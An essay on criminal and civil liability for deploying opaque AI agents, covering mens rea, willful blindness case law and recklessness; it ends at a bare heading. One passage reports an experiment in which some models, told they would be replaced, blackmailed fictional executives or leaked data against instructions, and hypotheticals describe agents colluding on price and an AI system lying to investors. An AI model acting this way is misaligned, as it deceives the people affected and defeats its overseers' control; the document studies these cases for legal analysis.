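# Is Deploying AI Agents That Nobody Can Interpret Reckless or Willfully Blind?

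## What is the question, and which mental states does the law distinguish?

Companies deploy AI agents whose inner workings nobody can fully explain. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or spending money. When an agent does harm, the legal position of the people behind it often depends on their mental state when they deployed it. Most crimes require both a forbidden act and a particular mental state, called mens rea (Latin for "guilty mind"). Recklessness and knowledge are two such states. Many courts also treat willful blindness as a form of knowledge. A person is willfully blind if they strongly suspect a fact and deliberately avoid confirming it. A company that deploys an agent it cannot explain knows that it lacks this understanding, and lawyers disagree about the legal consequences.

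### Agents, developers and deployers

*AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which recommends law reform for England and Wales, gives the example of an AI agent told to plan and book a holiday. The agent splits the goal into steps: it picks a destination, looks for rooms within the budget, books flights through a web browser and saves the boarding passes. It may also negotiate over the room with the hotel's own agent while no human watches either of them. In a more troubling variant, two competitors' agents collude on price without either company knowing. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, defines "agent" broadly enough to include systems that work under some human supervision. The broad definition is more useful here because few companies give up supervision altogether.

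A developer trains or builds the model or agent. A deployer puts it to use, inside an organization or for the public. A laboratory that trains a model and then runs it as a commercial chatbot is both. A bank that builds another company's model into its customer-service chatbot is only a deployer; Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practicing lawyers on criminal liability, calls such a bank an "integrator". Supply chains can be longer. In the Law Commission's example of a medical diagnosis system, one company trains the underlying model, another adapts it, a third may write the surrounding software, and a healthcare provider uses the result on patients. The provider can switch the system off at any time but may have had little influence over its design. These parties differ a good deal in what they could have found out beforehand.

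### Two kinds of ignorance

An agent is opaque when nobody can explain its internal process well enough to say why it acts as it does. Trade secrecy causes some of this opacity, but disclosure would not eliminate it. The Law Commission points out that even experts with full access to the technical details may be unable to say why a system produced a given output. Herbosch notes that methods for explaining a model after the fact do not always suffice. Often, a deployer can avoid this kind of ignorance only by not using such agents.

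Not knowing how an agent behaves in a given setting is different from not knowing how it works inside. Suppose a shop lets an agent issue refunds and wants to know whether it will invent a refund policy when a customer is insistent enough. The shop can run a few thousand simulated conversations and count how often this happens, without looking inside the agent.

Herbosch distinguishes the two as explainability and foreseeability. He also describes the limits of testing. Errors are unavoidable if people use a system often enough, some arise only in situations that the training data did not cover, and each further gain in accuracy takes more resources than the last. Good results can also mislead, as Herbosch illustrates with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the body language of the person asking. An agent that passes its tests may likewise rely on something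 that will be missing once it is in use. Testing therefore reduces ignorance about an agent's behavior but does not eliminate it.

Researchers can observe specific harmful behavior in a model without being able to explain its internals. The Law Commission describes an experiment in which the AI developer Anthropic gave 16 advanced models access to email and sensitive information in a fictitious company, then told the models that the company would replace them or had changed its goals. Some models blackmailed fictional executives or leaked information to fictional competitors, even when expressly instructed not to.

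Knowing that advanced agents are opaque in general can carry very different legal weight from suspecting that a particular agent with access to the company's email may send confidential files to a competitor. Just Security's guide rates the chance of criminal liability as low for developers who are merely aware of generalized risks, and considerably higher for those who ignore repeated, credible warnings of a particular serious harm.

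### The ladder of mental states

The most influential American definitions of mental states are in section 2.02 of the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1962), a template for criminal legislation. The Code has no legal force of its own, but legislatures have borrowed from it heavily. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) reviews the law of twenty-five states whose provisions on mental states were influenced by the Code. One of the closest copies is the New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability*, a section of that state's criminal code. Congress never adopted the scheme for federal crimes, but federal judges still turn to the Code for guidance. A federal commission once counted 78 different mental-state terms in the main federal criminal code, according to *Mens Rea* (Foster, 2021), a report written for Congress.

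The Code lists four mental states, from most to least blameworthy. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) illustrates all four with the example of a glass at a crowded rooftop restaurant.

- Purpose: the person's conscious object is to cause the result. A patron throws the glass at a fan of the opposing team, hoping to hit him.
- Knowledge: the person is aware that the result is practically certain, whether or not they want it. A patron drops the glass onto a crowd, sure that it will hit someone but not aiming to hurt anybody.
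- Recklessness: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A patron sets the glass on the ledge, realizes that somebody may well knock it off, and leaves it there. Somebody bumps it, and it hits a person below.
- Negligence: the person should have been aware of such a risk and was not. A patron sets the glass on the same ledge without a thought for the street, and the same accident follows.

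The physical events in the last two cases are identical, and the only difference is whether the patron thought of the danger. In both cases, the Code also requires that the patron's conduct be a "gross deviation" from what a law-abiding or reasonable person would have done, so everyday carelessness is not even negligence under the Code.

Strict liability sits below the ladder because the defendant's mental state is irrelevant. If a city fined every patron whose glass fell from a roof, even a patron who had carefully wedged the glass against a wall would have to pay. According to the Congressional Research Service, strict liability offenses generally concern things such as explosives and toxic substances, which are dangerous enough that people should expect them to be regulated. The Code limits strict liability to minor violations and to offenses in other statutes where the legislature plainly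 intended it.

Proof of a higher mental state satisfies a requirement for a lower one, so a prosecutor who must prove recklessness can succeed by proving knowledge. Where a statute names no mental state, recklessness is enough under the Code. In the same situation, according to Foster, federal courts typically require at least knowledge of the facts that make the conduct wrongful.

### Acts, circumstances and results

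An offense usually has more than one element, and each may require a different mental state. The Code's drafters divided these elements into conduct, circumstances and results. Foster's example comes from a nineteenth-century English law on killing house pigeons. To convict someone of "knowingly killing a house pigeon" under the Code's approach, a prosecutor would have to prove that the defendant knew he was killing a bird and knew it was a house pigeon. A defendant who thought it was a wild pigeon would lack knowledge of the circumstance.

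The Code sets different thresholds for knowing a circumstance and knowing a result. A person knows that a circumstance exists if they are aware of a high probability that it does, unless they actually believe that it does not. To know that a result will follow, they must be aware that it is practically certain.

The falsity of a statement is a circumstance, so a deployer that thinks a particular statement from its agent is highly likely to be false, and lets it go out anyway, may count as knowing that it was false. Damage to a computer is a result, so a deployer that thinks its agent is highly likely to cause such damage does not yet know this in the Code's sense, though the deployer may well be reckless.

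The main federal computer-crime statute, section 1030 in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, mixes mental states within a single paragraph. That paragraph contains three offenses of damaging a protected computer, a category that includes computers used in interstate commerce.

| What the defendant did | Mental state toward the damage | Maximum prison term, first offense |
|---|---|---|
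| Knowingly transmitted a program, code or command | Intent | 10 years |
| Intentionally accessed the computer without authorization | Recklessness | 5 years |
| Intentionally accessed the computer without authorization, causing loss as well as damage | None specified | 1 year |

The ten-year and five-year maximums apply only if the offense caused one of several listed harms, such as physical injury or losses of at least $5,000 in a year. In the middle row, recklessness applies only to the damage. The access must still be intentional, so a deployer that never meant for anyone's computer to be accessed would not commit that offense, however careless it was.

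### What depends on the rung

For the harms listed in the table, moving from recklessness to intent doubles the maximum term. The mental state required for a conviction can also affect the sentence for a later crime. Under the Armed Career Criminal Act, a person with three violent felony convictions who is then caught with a gun faces at least 15 years in prison. The US Supreme Court decided that offenses requiring only recklessness do not count toward the three, according to Willamette Law Online's *Borden v. United States* (2021). Justice Kagan's plurality opinion relied on the Code's definitions, as the American Law Institute's *US Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code* (2021) reports. She ranked recklessness below knowledge because a reckless person shows insufficient concern about a risk.

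For some offenses, the less culpable mental states are not enough. Perjury in England requires that the witness knew the statement was false or did not believe it to be true. Under US federal law, aiding a crime generally requires a purpose that the crime succeed, and Just Security's guide stresses that knowledge plus indifference is not normally enough.

Civil claims for compensation often require only ordinary negligence, without a gross deviation from reasonable care. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on law and technology, published its final statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The statement covers harm that nobody inflicted deliberately. Its central conclusion, as summarised by the law firm Freshfields, is that existing law can generally deal with AI harms. *FutureProof* (2026), from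 the law firm Mills & Reeve, explains that negligence is the main route to compensation when the victim has no contract with the defendant.

General awareness that an agent is unpredictable does more to establish liability in negligence than in a criminal trial. The Law Commission imagines a household robot that injures an infant for reasons nobody can establish, after an enormous number of tests without such an accident. Even a very small risk can be reasonably foreseeable in negligence, and the claimant does not have to show that anyone could have foreseen the exact mechanism. The makers could still avoid liability by proving that they took all reasonable precautions.

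Negligence is not enough for some civil claims. A claim for receiving misappropriated trust property requires that the recipient knew of the breach of trust. Section 1030, as published on govinfo, lets victims of computer crime sue under it, but not for negligent software design.

### Whose mind a court examines

A court looks for these mental states in people, and in companies through their people. An AI system has no legal personality in English law, so nobody can sue or prosecute it. Herbosch describes current law as treating agents as tools. The Model Penal Code's definition of a "person" covers human beings and, where relevant, corporations and unincorporated associations. Some scholars would give advanced AI systems a limited legal personality, partly to make sure that someone is answerable for the harm. The Law Commission records the objection that developers could then use the system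 as a liability shield. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports on a bill from state legislator Adrielle Camuel to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability.

In another of the Law Commission's examples, a company lets an AI system handle all its communications with investors. The system learns that false claims about the company's products persuade people to sign agreements, and it starts making such claims. No employee reads the messages before they go out. English law makes it an offense to issue false statements knowingly or recklessly in order to induce such agreements. The company knows that the system is writing to investors, but it does not know of any particular false statement. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would have to show that the company was aware of a risk of false statements and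 took that risk unreasonably. The Commission thinks that both knowledge and recklessness may be difficult to prove.

In a variation of this case, an employee hears before launch that the system lied to mock investors in a trial run, and the manager in charge decides not to look at the results. The system is as opaque as before, but the company now has a specific reason to suspect that it will lie after launch, and the manager has chosen not to find out.

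The question for recklessness is therefore whether a company that deploys an opaque agent consciously takes a substantial and unjustifiable risk of the particular harm that the offense covers. The question for willful blindness is whether the law can treat the company as having knowledge if it avoided information that would have revealed how the agent behaves.

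## When do common-law courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge?

Common-law courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge when a person actually suspected a particular fact and chose not to find out whether it was true. They disagree about how strong the suspicion has to be, whether the person's reason for not checking matters, and whether it must be shown that checking would have revealed the truth. Many of the leading cases concern people who carried drugs across a border, but courts have applied the same rule to bank officers, landlords and a maker of deep fryers.

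The doctrine began in England. In *R v Sleep* (1861), the defendant had shipped a cask of copper, and some of the pieces bore the broad arrow, a mark of government property. Possessing marked stores was an offense. The jury was not satisfied that he knew of the mark, though it thought he had reasonable means of finding out. The judges quashed his conviction, which showed that having the means to find out was not enough to convict. One judge observed that the jury had found neither that the man knew nor that he had willfully shut his eyes, implying that willfully shutting one's eyes could be enough.

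English courts had firmly established the doctrine of willful blindness by the end of the nineteenth century, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), which also traces the early American cases. In 1882 a federal trial judge warned a jury against the "great misapprehension" that people may close their eyes to every source of information and then plead that they saw nothing. In 1899 the Supreme Court considered a law against bank officers willfully certifying checks that the customer's account could not cover. The Court said an officer broke that law if he purposely kept himself ignorant of whether the customer had money in the bank.

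### Jewell and the Model Penal Code

The best-known American case is *United States v. Jewell* (1976), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A man in a Tijuana bar offered to sell marijuana to Jewell and a friend, then offered Jewell $100 to drive a car into the United States. The friend refused because the offer "didn't sound right". Jewell accepted, although he thought the car probably contained something illegal. He looked in the glove compartment, under the front seat and in the trunk, found nothing, and concluded that the border officers would find nothing either. He had noticed a secret compartment, which held 110 pounds of marijuana, but did not try to open it. Judge Kleinfeld recounted these details in the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Heredia* (2007).

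Jewell said he did not know that the drugs were there. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict him even if this was true, provided that his ignorance was "solely and entirely" the result of a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth. The appeals court upheld the conviction. It reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, a claim that philosophers and judges still dispute, and that people ordinarily "know" things they are not absolutely certain of. The majority also worried about a stricter rule, because many couriers could truthfully testify that they had never confirmed what they were carrying.

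The Model Penal Code had dealt with the same problem fourteen years earlier. Section 2.02(7) counts awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge of it, unless the person actually believes otherwise. *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (Sarch, 2017) quotes the Code's commentary, which makes clear that the drafters meant this to cover what British writers called "wilful blindness" or "connivance". Yet the section does not mention avoidance, so people who are aware of a high probability have knowledge under the Code whether they avoided the truth, looked for it and failed, or never had a chance to look.

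Suppose Jewell had tried to open the secret compartment with a screwdriver, failed, and driven on, still thinking it very probably held drugs. He would have known about the drugs under the Code, but he would have had a good defense under the instruction at his trial because he had tried to learn the truth. Conversely, a driver who deliberately refuses to look inside a car, but sees only a modest chance that it contains drugs, lacks knowledge under the Code.

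Anthony Kennedy, then a judge on the Ninth Circuit, dissented in *Jewell* with three colleagues because the jury instruction left out the Code's safeguards. It did not require jurors to find that Jewell was aware of a high probability that the car contained drugs. Kennedy gave the example of a child on vacation in Mexico whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package. The child may decide to take it home without learning what is inside, but Kennedy considered him innocent unless he is aware that it very probably contains drugs. The instruction also did not tell jurors to acquit Jewell if he actually believed that the car contained no drugs. The majority had accepted in a footnote that juries should hear both points, and the Ninth Circuit repeated this the following year in the case of a man arrested alone in a truck carrying marijuana.

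### Deliberate steps to avoid learning

Over the next three decades, nearly every federal appeals court adopted some version of the doctrine. The Supreme Court consolidated these versions in *Global-Tech*, a civil patent case. SEB, a French company, had invented a deep fryer whose outer surface stays cool and held a US patent on it. In 1997 an American competitor, Sunbeam, asked the Hong Kong manufacturer Pentalpha to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where SEB's products carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, without telling him that the fryer was a copy. The lawyer failed to find SEB's patent and wrote that the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found. Pentalpha began selling to Sunbeam the same month.

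SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe its patent. The Court held that this kind of liability requires knowledge that the induced acts infringe, and SEB had no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew of the patent before April 1998, when Sunbeam told it that SEB had gone to court. The appeals court had found it sufficient that Pentalpha deliberately disregarded a known risk. Eight of the nine justices thought that standard too low. They stated two requirements for willful blindness:

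1. The defendant must personally believe that a fact very probably exists.
2. The defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

The justices nevertheless ruled for SEB, because a jury could easily have found both. Pentalpha had researched the market and knew that SEB's fryer was valuable enough to copy. Its chief executive, John Sham, was a named inventor on many US patents and knew that products made for overseas markets usually carry no US patent markings. The Court found it even more telling that he withheld the information from the lawyer, and could think of no motive for doing so except to prepare a claim of "plausible deniability".

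The second requirement separates this test from the Code's definition. The Court explained that a reckless defendant merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk of wrongdoing, while a willfully blind one "can almost be said to have actually known the critical facts". The test also leaves out the Code's exception for people who actually believe that the fact does not exist. Kennedy, who had since joined the Supreme Court and was the only dissenter, pointed to this gap. He argued that a company cannot be said to know that its product infringes a patent if it sees a high probability of infringement but concludes that there is none.

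Pentalpha actively withheld information from its own lawyer, whereas many defendants simply fail to ask. The Court criticized the lower court for not requiring "active efforts" to avoid knowledge, which suggests that failing to ask is not enough. But the decisions it listed as agreeing with its test include one that describes a defendant who "intentionally failed to investigate" and another that refers to "active indifference to the truth".

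Lower courts have continued to convict people who only failed to ask. In a nonprecedential ruling, the Ninth Circuit (2016) considered the case of a man whom strangers had offered $200 to unload unidentified cargo from a boat. He rode in a van for hours and reached a deserted beach at midnight, and a witness said people in the van were audibly discussing how to unload marijuana. The court held that a jury could treat his failure to ask questions in such suspicious circumstances as deliberate ignorance.

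### The reason for not asking

American courts are divided on whether a person's reason for avoiding information matters. Border agents stopped Carmen Heredia as she drove her aunt's car from Nogales to Tucson with her mother, another aunt and two children. They found 349 pounds of marijuana in the trunk, surrounded by dryer sheets, apparently to mask the smell. Heredia had noticed a smell of detergent before setting out. The aunt who owned the car said she had spilled fabric softener, but Heredia did not believe her. Heredia also saw that her mother was nervous and carrying a lot of cash despite having no job. She admitted suspecting drugs, but said she did so only after passing the last freeway exit before the checkpoint, when stopping to look would have been dangerous.

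The defendant in *Heredia* argued that the jury should have to find that she stayed ignorant in order to give herself a defense. The majority refused to add this requirement. It thought the word "deliberately" already protected people with no real choice, since someone who fails to investigate because of coercion or an emergency has not deliberately avoided the truth. Jurors could also have disbelieved her about when she became suspicious.

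Judge Kleinfeld agreed that the conviction should stand but would have required that the defendant stayed ignorant in order to avoid criminal responsibility. He argued that without this requirement, the doctrine covers people whom nobody regards as criminals. FedEx is so large that it must sometimes carry drugs, but it doesn't open every package because doing so would take time and money and offend customers. A man who puts his aging hippie mother's suitcase in the car for Thanksgiving may also suspect that it contains drugs, and Kleinfeld saw no reason to make him search it.

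FedEx is a less troubling example than Kleinfeld suggested, because the company is not aware of a high probability that any particular package contains drugs. The suitcase example is harder, because a son who thinks the suitcase very probably contains marijuana, but doesn't look out of respect for his mother, satisfies the majority's test but not Kleinfeld's. Sarch lists decisions from five federal circuits, including the Ninth, that don't require a motive of self-protection, and from three others, the Eighth, Tenth and Eleventh, that do. He also notes that courts cannot excuse everyone who had a reason not to investigate, since almost anyone who chooses to remain ignorant does so to avoid some disadvantage of finding out.

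### Evidence of knowledge or a substitute for it

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Adili Chibuike Ejike v Public Prosecutor* (2019) explains that courts use the term "willful blindness" in two ways. Sometimes they mean that a defendant's failure to ask is evidence that he already knew. For example, a man who shows no curiosity about a heavy, oddly smelling suitcase may already know what is inside. At other times they accept that the defendant did not know, but treat him in law as though he did. The Singapore court would reserve the term for the second case, since a person who actually knows is not blind.

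English criminal law has generally treated deliberate ignorance as evidence of knowledge. In *Westminster City Council v Croyalgrange Ltd* (1986), a company had let premises to a tenant who ran a sex establishment there without a license. The company knew about the business, but the prosecution had not shown that its director knew the license was missing. The council argued before the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, that it did not have to show this, and lost, according to a summary of *Westminster City Council v Croyalgrange Ltd and Another*. The prosecution had to prove knowledge of the missing license, but it could do so with evidence that the defendant had deliberately shut his eyes to the obvious, or had not inquired because he suspected the truth and did not want it confirmed.

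Australian courts insist even more firmly on proof of actual knowledge. In *Pereira v DPP* (1988), the High Court of Australia said that suspicious circumstances combined with a failure to inquire may support an inference that the accused knew. But knowledge must be the only rational inference from the evidence, and the accused must personally have had it. It is not enough that a hypothetical person in the same position would have realized the truth. So if an Australian jury believes that a courier only suspected he was carrying drugs, it cannot convict him of an offense that requires knowledge.

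The Supreme Court of Canada, by contrast, allows willful blindness to replace knowledge. In *Sansregret v The Queen* (1985), a man broke into his former partner's home and terrorized her, and she submitted to sex out of fear. She had reported him to the police after a similar attack a few weeks earlier. The trial judge accepted that he honestly believed she had consented, but the Supreme Court held him guilty of rape because he had been willfully blind to her obvious lack of consent. It said a person is willfully blind when he sees the need to inquire but chooses not to because he does not wish to know the truth. In *R v Briscoe* (2010), the same court said the suspicion must be real and the ignorance deliberate, so merely failing to ask is not enough.

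### Suspicion of a specific fact

A vague sense that something is wrong does not make a person willfully blind. The fullest discussion of this point comes from English insurance law, where judges speak of "blind-eye knowledge". In 1990 a fire broke out in the engine room of the *Star Sea*, a cargo ship. The master waited about two and a half hours before using the carbon dioxide system, which then failed to put the fire out. By statute, the insurers were not liable for losses due to unseaworthiness if the owners had knowingly sent the ship to sea in that state. The insurers refused to pay, arguing that the owners had turned a blind eye to the master's incompetence and to defective dampers.

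The insurers lost in the House of Lords in *Manifest Shipping Company Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Company Ltd* (2001). Lord Clyde said that blind-eye knowledge requires at least a suspicion of a truth that one does not want to know and refuses to investigate. The trial judge had not found that the owners suspected the master of any incompetence, let alone in the respect that mattered, or that they suspected a problem with the dampers.

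Lord Scott, in a passage that *Adili* quotes, warned that "suspicion" can mean anything from "a vague feeling of unease" to a firm belief. He said that suspicion can support a finding of blind-eye knowledge only if it is "firmly grounded and targeted on specific facts". Otherwise courts would be punishing gross negligence as if it were blind-eye knowledge. Lord Hobhouse suggested asking why the person did not inquire. Under his test, people had blind-eye knowledge if they did not want to know for certain, but not if they were lazy or grossly negligent, or believed that nothing was wrong.

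Criminal courts have adopted Lord Scott's requirement from insurance law, and the reasons for it are stronger when a person's liberty is at stake. The American tests are worded differently but lead to a similar result. The U.S. Supreme Court requires a belief that a particular fact very probably exists, and a person can hardly believe that about an unspecified problem. By the same reasoning, a company that knows only that its AI agent is opaque does not yet suspect any particular fact about what the agent does.

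The accused must also have suspected the particular fact that matters for the offense. In *Adili*, the prosecutor put it to the accused that he "had reasons to suspect that there was something illegal" in a suitcase. The court objected that the prosecutor had asked about reasons for suspicion instead of whether the accused personally suspected anything, and that "something illegal" did not identify what he was supposed to have suspected. A courier who thinks he is smuggling counterfeit watches may know that he is breaking the law, but he does not suspect drugs.

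### Whether an inquiry would have revealed the truth

Adili Chibuike Ejike, an unemployed trader from a Nigerian village, asked a childhood friend for money. The friend promised him 200,000 to 300,000 naira (about $1,300 to $2,000 at the time). Another friend gave him $4,900 in cash, false business cards, a false vaccination certificate and a suitcase to deliver to an unnamed person in Singapore. Officers at Changi Airport found nearly two kilograms of methamphetamine in the suitcase. The trial judge convicted him and imposed the mandatory death sentence.

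The prosecution accepted that he had not actually known about the drugs and argued that he was willfully blind to them. The Singapore Court of Appeal held that it had to prove three things beyond reasonable doubt:

- Adili had a "clear, grounded and targeted suspicion" of the fact in question.
- He had reasonable means of inquiry that would have led him to the truth.
- He deliberately refused to use them, in order to avoid the legal consequences of knowing.

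The court acquitted Adili because the inquiries open to him would not have revealed the drugs. He could have opened the suitcase, which was unlocked, but the drugs were inside its lining. An officer trained to search luggage had taken out the clothes and felt along the lining without finding anything, and her colleagues found the drugs only when they cut the lining open after an X-ray. Adili could also have asked his friends, but they were evidently hiding the drugs from him and would not have told him the truth.

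The court reasoned that willful blindness can stand in for knowledge only if the person did not know because they refused to look. If looking would have made no difference, the refusal did not cause the ignorance. One drawback of this rule is that the better employers hide the drugs, the safer their couriers are from conviction. A prosecutor can still argue that a courier actually knew, but the prosecution here had given up that argument at trial.

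The American tests have no such requirement, though the question can arise in another form. Heredia said the key she had been given did not open the trunk, and agents had to break the lock with a screwdriver. In Singapore she could have argued that she had no reasonable means of inquiry. A prosecutor could have pointed to testimony that her husband opened the trunk at her aunt's house while she was there, and replied that she could have looked then.

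The Singapore judges limited their ruling to whether a person knew that a hidden item was in his possession. They suggested, without deciding, that a person who knows he has a package may be willfully blind to what kind of drug it contains if he was suspicious but did not check because he was indifferent. According to the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Rahmat bin Karimon v PP* (2021), the court has since held that prosecutors cannot rely on a statutory presumption to establish willful blindness about the nature of a drug either.

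The table compares the main tests. The Australian entries differ in kind from the rest because courts there look for actual knowledge.

| Jurisdiction or code | Degree of suspicion | How specific | Available means of inquiry | Motive for avoiding them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code | Awareness of a high probability, with no actual belief to the contrary | Existence of a particular fact | Not required | Not required, and neither is avoidance |
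| US federal courts | Belief in a high probability | Existence of a particular fact | No separate test, but lack of a real choice can show that avoidance was not deliberate | Avoidance must be deliberate; some circuits also require an aim of securing a defense |
| England, criminal law | Suspicion of the truth, or facts that are obvious | The fact that the offense requires, such as a missing license | No separate test | Not wanting confirmation |
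| England, marine insurance | Firmly grounded suspicion | Targeted on specific facts | No separate test | Not wanting to know for certain |
| Canada | Suspicion strong enough that the person sees the need to inquire | The fact that the offense requires | No separate test | Not wanting to know the truth |
| Australia | Knowledge must be the only rational inference | The fact that the offense requires | Part of the evidence | Part of the evidence |
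| Singapore, possession of drugs | Clear and grounded suspicion | Targeted on the fact in question | Reasonable means that would have revealed the truth | Avoiding the legal consequences of knowing |

According to the Max Planck Institute's research project *Blame for Ignorance?*, some US states have explicitly refused to adopt the doctrine of willful blindness, while Spain has imported it into a civil-law system.

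### Knowledge but not purpose

Willful blindness can substitute only for knowledge. If an offense requires that the defendant wanted a result or acted to bring it about, deliberate ignorance does not satisfy that requirement. In her dissent in *Heredia*, Judge Graber described willful blindness as "at least one step removed from intention". Sarch likewise says the doctrine is unlikely to feature in many prosecutions for attempt, because an attempted crime requires intent.

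In Canada, a person who helps with a murder is guilty of it only if they know that the killer intends to kill and they mean to help. In *Briscoe*, the defendant drove a group to a golf course, where some of them raped and murdered a 13-year-old girl. He told police he had said the others could do what they wanted, but not around him, because he did not want to see anything. The trial judge acquitted him, but Alberta's Court of Appeal ordered a new trial. The Supreme Court upheld that order because the trial judge had not considered whether Briscoe was willfully blind to what the others intended. Willful blindness could substitute for knowledge of their intent, but the prosecution would still have to prove that he meant to help.

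The Model Penal Code also limits the doctrine to existing facts, because knowledge of a result requires practical certainty. A person who refuses to find out whether a barrel contains poison can be willfully blind to its contents. But a high probability that the barrel will leak next month does not amount to knowledge that it will.

When recklessness is enough for a conviction, prosecutors rarely need to treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Someone who strongly suspects that a suitcase contains drugs and carries it anyway is usually taking an unjustified risk. Sarch agrees that willfully ignorant people are generally at least reckless.

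### The ostrich instruction

American lawyers call the jury instruction on deliberate ignorance an "ostrich instruction". Critics fear that it will lead jurors to convict people for being careless. The law asks what the defendant personally believed, but jurors rarely have direct evidence of that. They have circumstantial evidence, such as a smell of detergent or a nervous mother, and may ask what a sensible person would have done in response. Kennedy warned in *Jewell* that jurors might convict a driver because a reasonable man would have inspected the car. In *Heredia*, Graber wrote for four dissenters that the majority had created a duty to investigate that is not in the drug statute, and had turned knowledge into something closer to negligence or recklessness. She pointed out that Congress had written a lower standard into neighboring provisions of the same statute, which apply to people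 who have "reasonable cause to believe" something.

The majority replied that jurors must find beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant was aware of a high probability of crime and deliberately avoided the truth, and that the instruction does not ask them to consider what a reasonable person would have believed. The judge at Heredia's trial had also told jurors not to find knowledge if she was "simply careless". The majority relied on the legal presumption that juries follow their instructions, and saw no reason to think that juries find mental states harder to judge than other questions. The Ninth Circuit's current model instruction, *Deliberate Ignorance*, goes further and excludes a defendant who was "negligent, careless, or foolish", but it does not mention recklessness, which Kleinfeld had also wanted excluded.

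Carefully worded jury instructions answer part of the criticism. But the presumption that jurors follow instructions is not evidence of how they actually reason. Lawyers and judges also get this distinction wrong. In *Adili*, a capital case without a jury, the prosecution argued at trial that the accused "ought to be assessed as a reasonable person". The trial judge then misunderstood which kind of willful blindness the prosecution was alleging, and the defense wrongly conceded that Adili possessed the drugs.

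Judges can also limit the harm by giving the instruction less often. *Heredia* requires them to ask first whether a jury that rejected actual knowledge could still rationally find willful blindness. If the evidence supports only a finding that the defendant knew everything or suspected nothing, the instruction has no purpose and may prompt a compromise verdict.

Some critics would do without the doctrine. *Wilful Blindness* (2014), an article in the *UBC Law Review*, calls it "confused and unnecessary". Graber thought ordinary inference was enough. If a husband stays out every Thursday night, won't say where he was and comes home with lipstick on his shirt, his wife's friends will say she "knows" about the affair, even if she refuses to confirm it. A sensible jury can draw the same kind of conclusion about a drug courier. The court in *Jewell* had already answered this argument. Some couriers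 truthfully say they never confirmed what they were carrying, and if only positive knowledge counts, a jury that believes them has to acquit. *Culpability in the Misuse of Drugs Act*, an article on Singapore's drug cases, instead proposes a separate offense that more accurately describes what the willfully blind person failed to do.

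## How much of a risk must someone see to be reckless?

No common-law system sets a numerical threshold for recklessness. The person must be aware of a risk, but how large the risk must be depends on how bad the harm would be and what good the conduct might do. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a stranger is far too high a risk to take for a joke, but a surgeon may properly operate on a patient who will probably die during the operation. Recklessness requires less foresight than willful blindness, because the person need not think the harm very probable.

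### The parts of the American definition

The Model Penal Code defines recklessness as conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, involving a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would have behaved (reproduced in Open Casebook's *Appendix*). *Attempt, Reckless Homicide, and Design* (2007), a law review article, describes conscious disregard of such a risk as the most common American formula for reckless homicide. Illinois's *720 ILCS 5/4-6* compares the defendant with a "reasonable person" instead of a law-abiding one, and South Carolina uses the term "criminal negligence" but defines it as reckless disregard for the safety of others.

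A person must know that a risk exists to disregard it consciously. He does not have to want or expect the harm, though civil-law courts that apply dolus eventualis also ask whether he accepted it. In the Law Commission's example of an AI system that writes to investors, a manager who hears that the system lied in a trial run knows of a risk of false statements. A manager who never thinks of that risk is at most negligent, even if it would have been obvious to somebody else. The Code makes one exception, treating people as reckless if they miss a risk because they got drunk voluntarily and would have noticed it sober.

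"Substantial" has no agreed numerical meaning. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains that state's version of the definition, says that nobody can specify precisely which risks a defendant may not ignore. Jurors have to weigh the nature and degree of the risk against the purpose of the conduct and the circumstances that the defendant knew about. Suppose a demolition crew accepts a one-in-500 chance that falling masonry will kill somebody, to save the ten minutes it would take to clear the street. Most jurors would probably call that reckless. They probably wouldn't say the same of a rescue pilot who accepts an equal chance of a fatal crash to save two climbers from freezing to death on a ledge. The calculation can also change if someone takes a small risk many times.

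The surgeon example at the start of this section is from the Code's chief drafter, quoted in the Hawaii commentary. The risk of death is substantial, but the surgeon is not reckless if she reasonably thinks that the patient has no safer chance. Good intentions alone would not protect her. Under the Code, the jury considers the facts as the defendant understood them, but decides for itself whether they justified the risk. A builder who honestly believes that a house is empty has not consciously risked anyone's life by knocking it down. But if he knows that people may be inside, sincerely thinking that finishing on schedule matters more is no defense.

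Jurors must judge whether a deviation is gross, and the drafters did not try to reduce that judgment to a rule. The drafters admitted that any way of stating it would "beg the question in the last analysis". According to the Hawaii State Legislature, jurors should consider a defendant's blindness or a blow to the head, but not his intelligence or temperament, because the standard would then no longer be objective.

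The harm that occurs must also fall within the risk that the defendant knew about. Section 2.03 of the Code allows some differences. A different person may suffer, or the harm may be less serious than the defendant feared. The result can also be a different event if it involves the same kind of harm and is not too remote or accidental. If a shop knows that its refund agent sometimes promises customers too much money, but the agent instead deletes a customer's records, a prosecutor would have to argue that both are the same kind of harm. Whether they are depends largely on how broadly the court describes the risk, because "loss to customers" covers both, while "overgenerous refunds" leaves out the deleted records.

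### England, Canada and Australia

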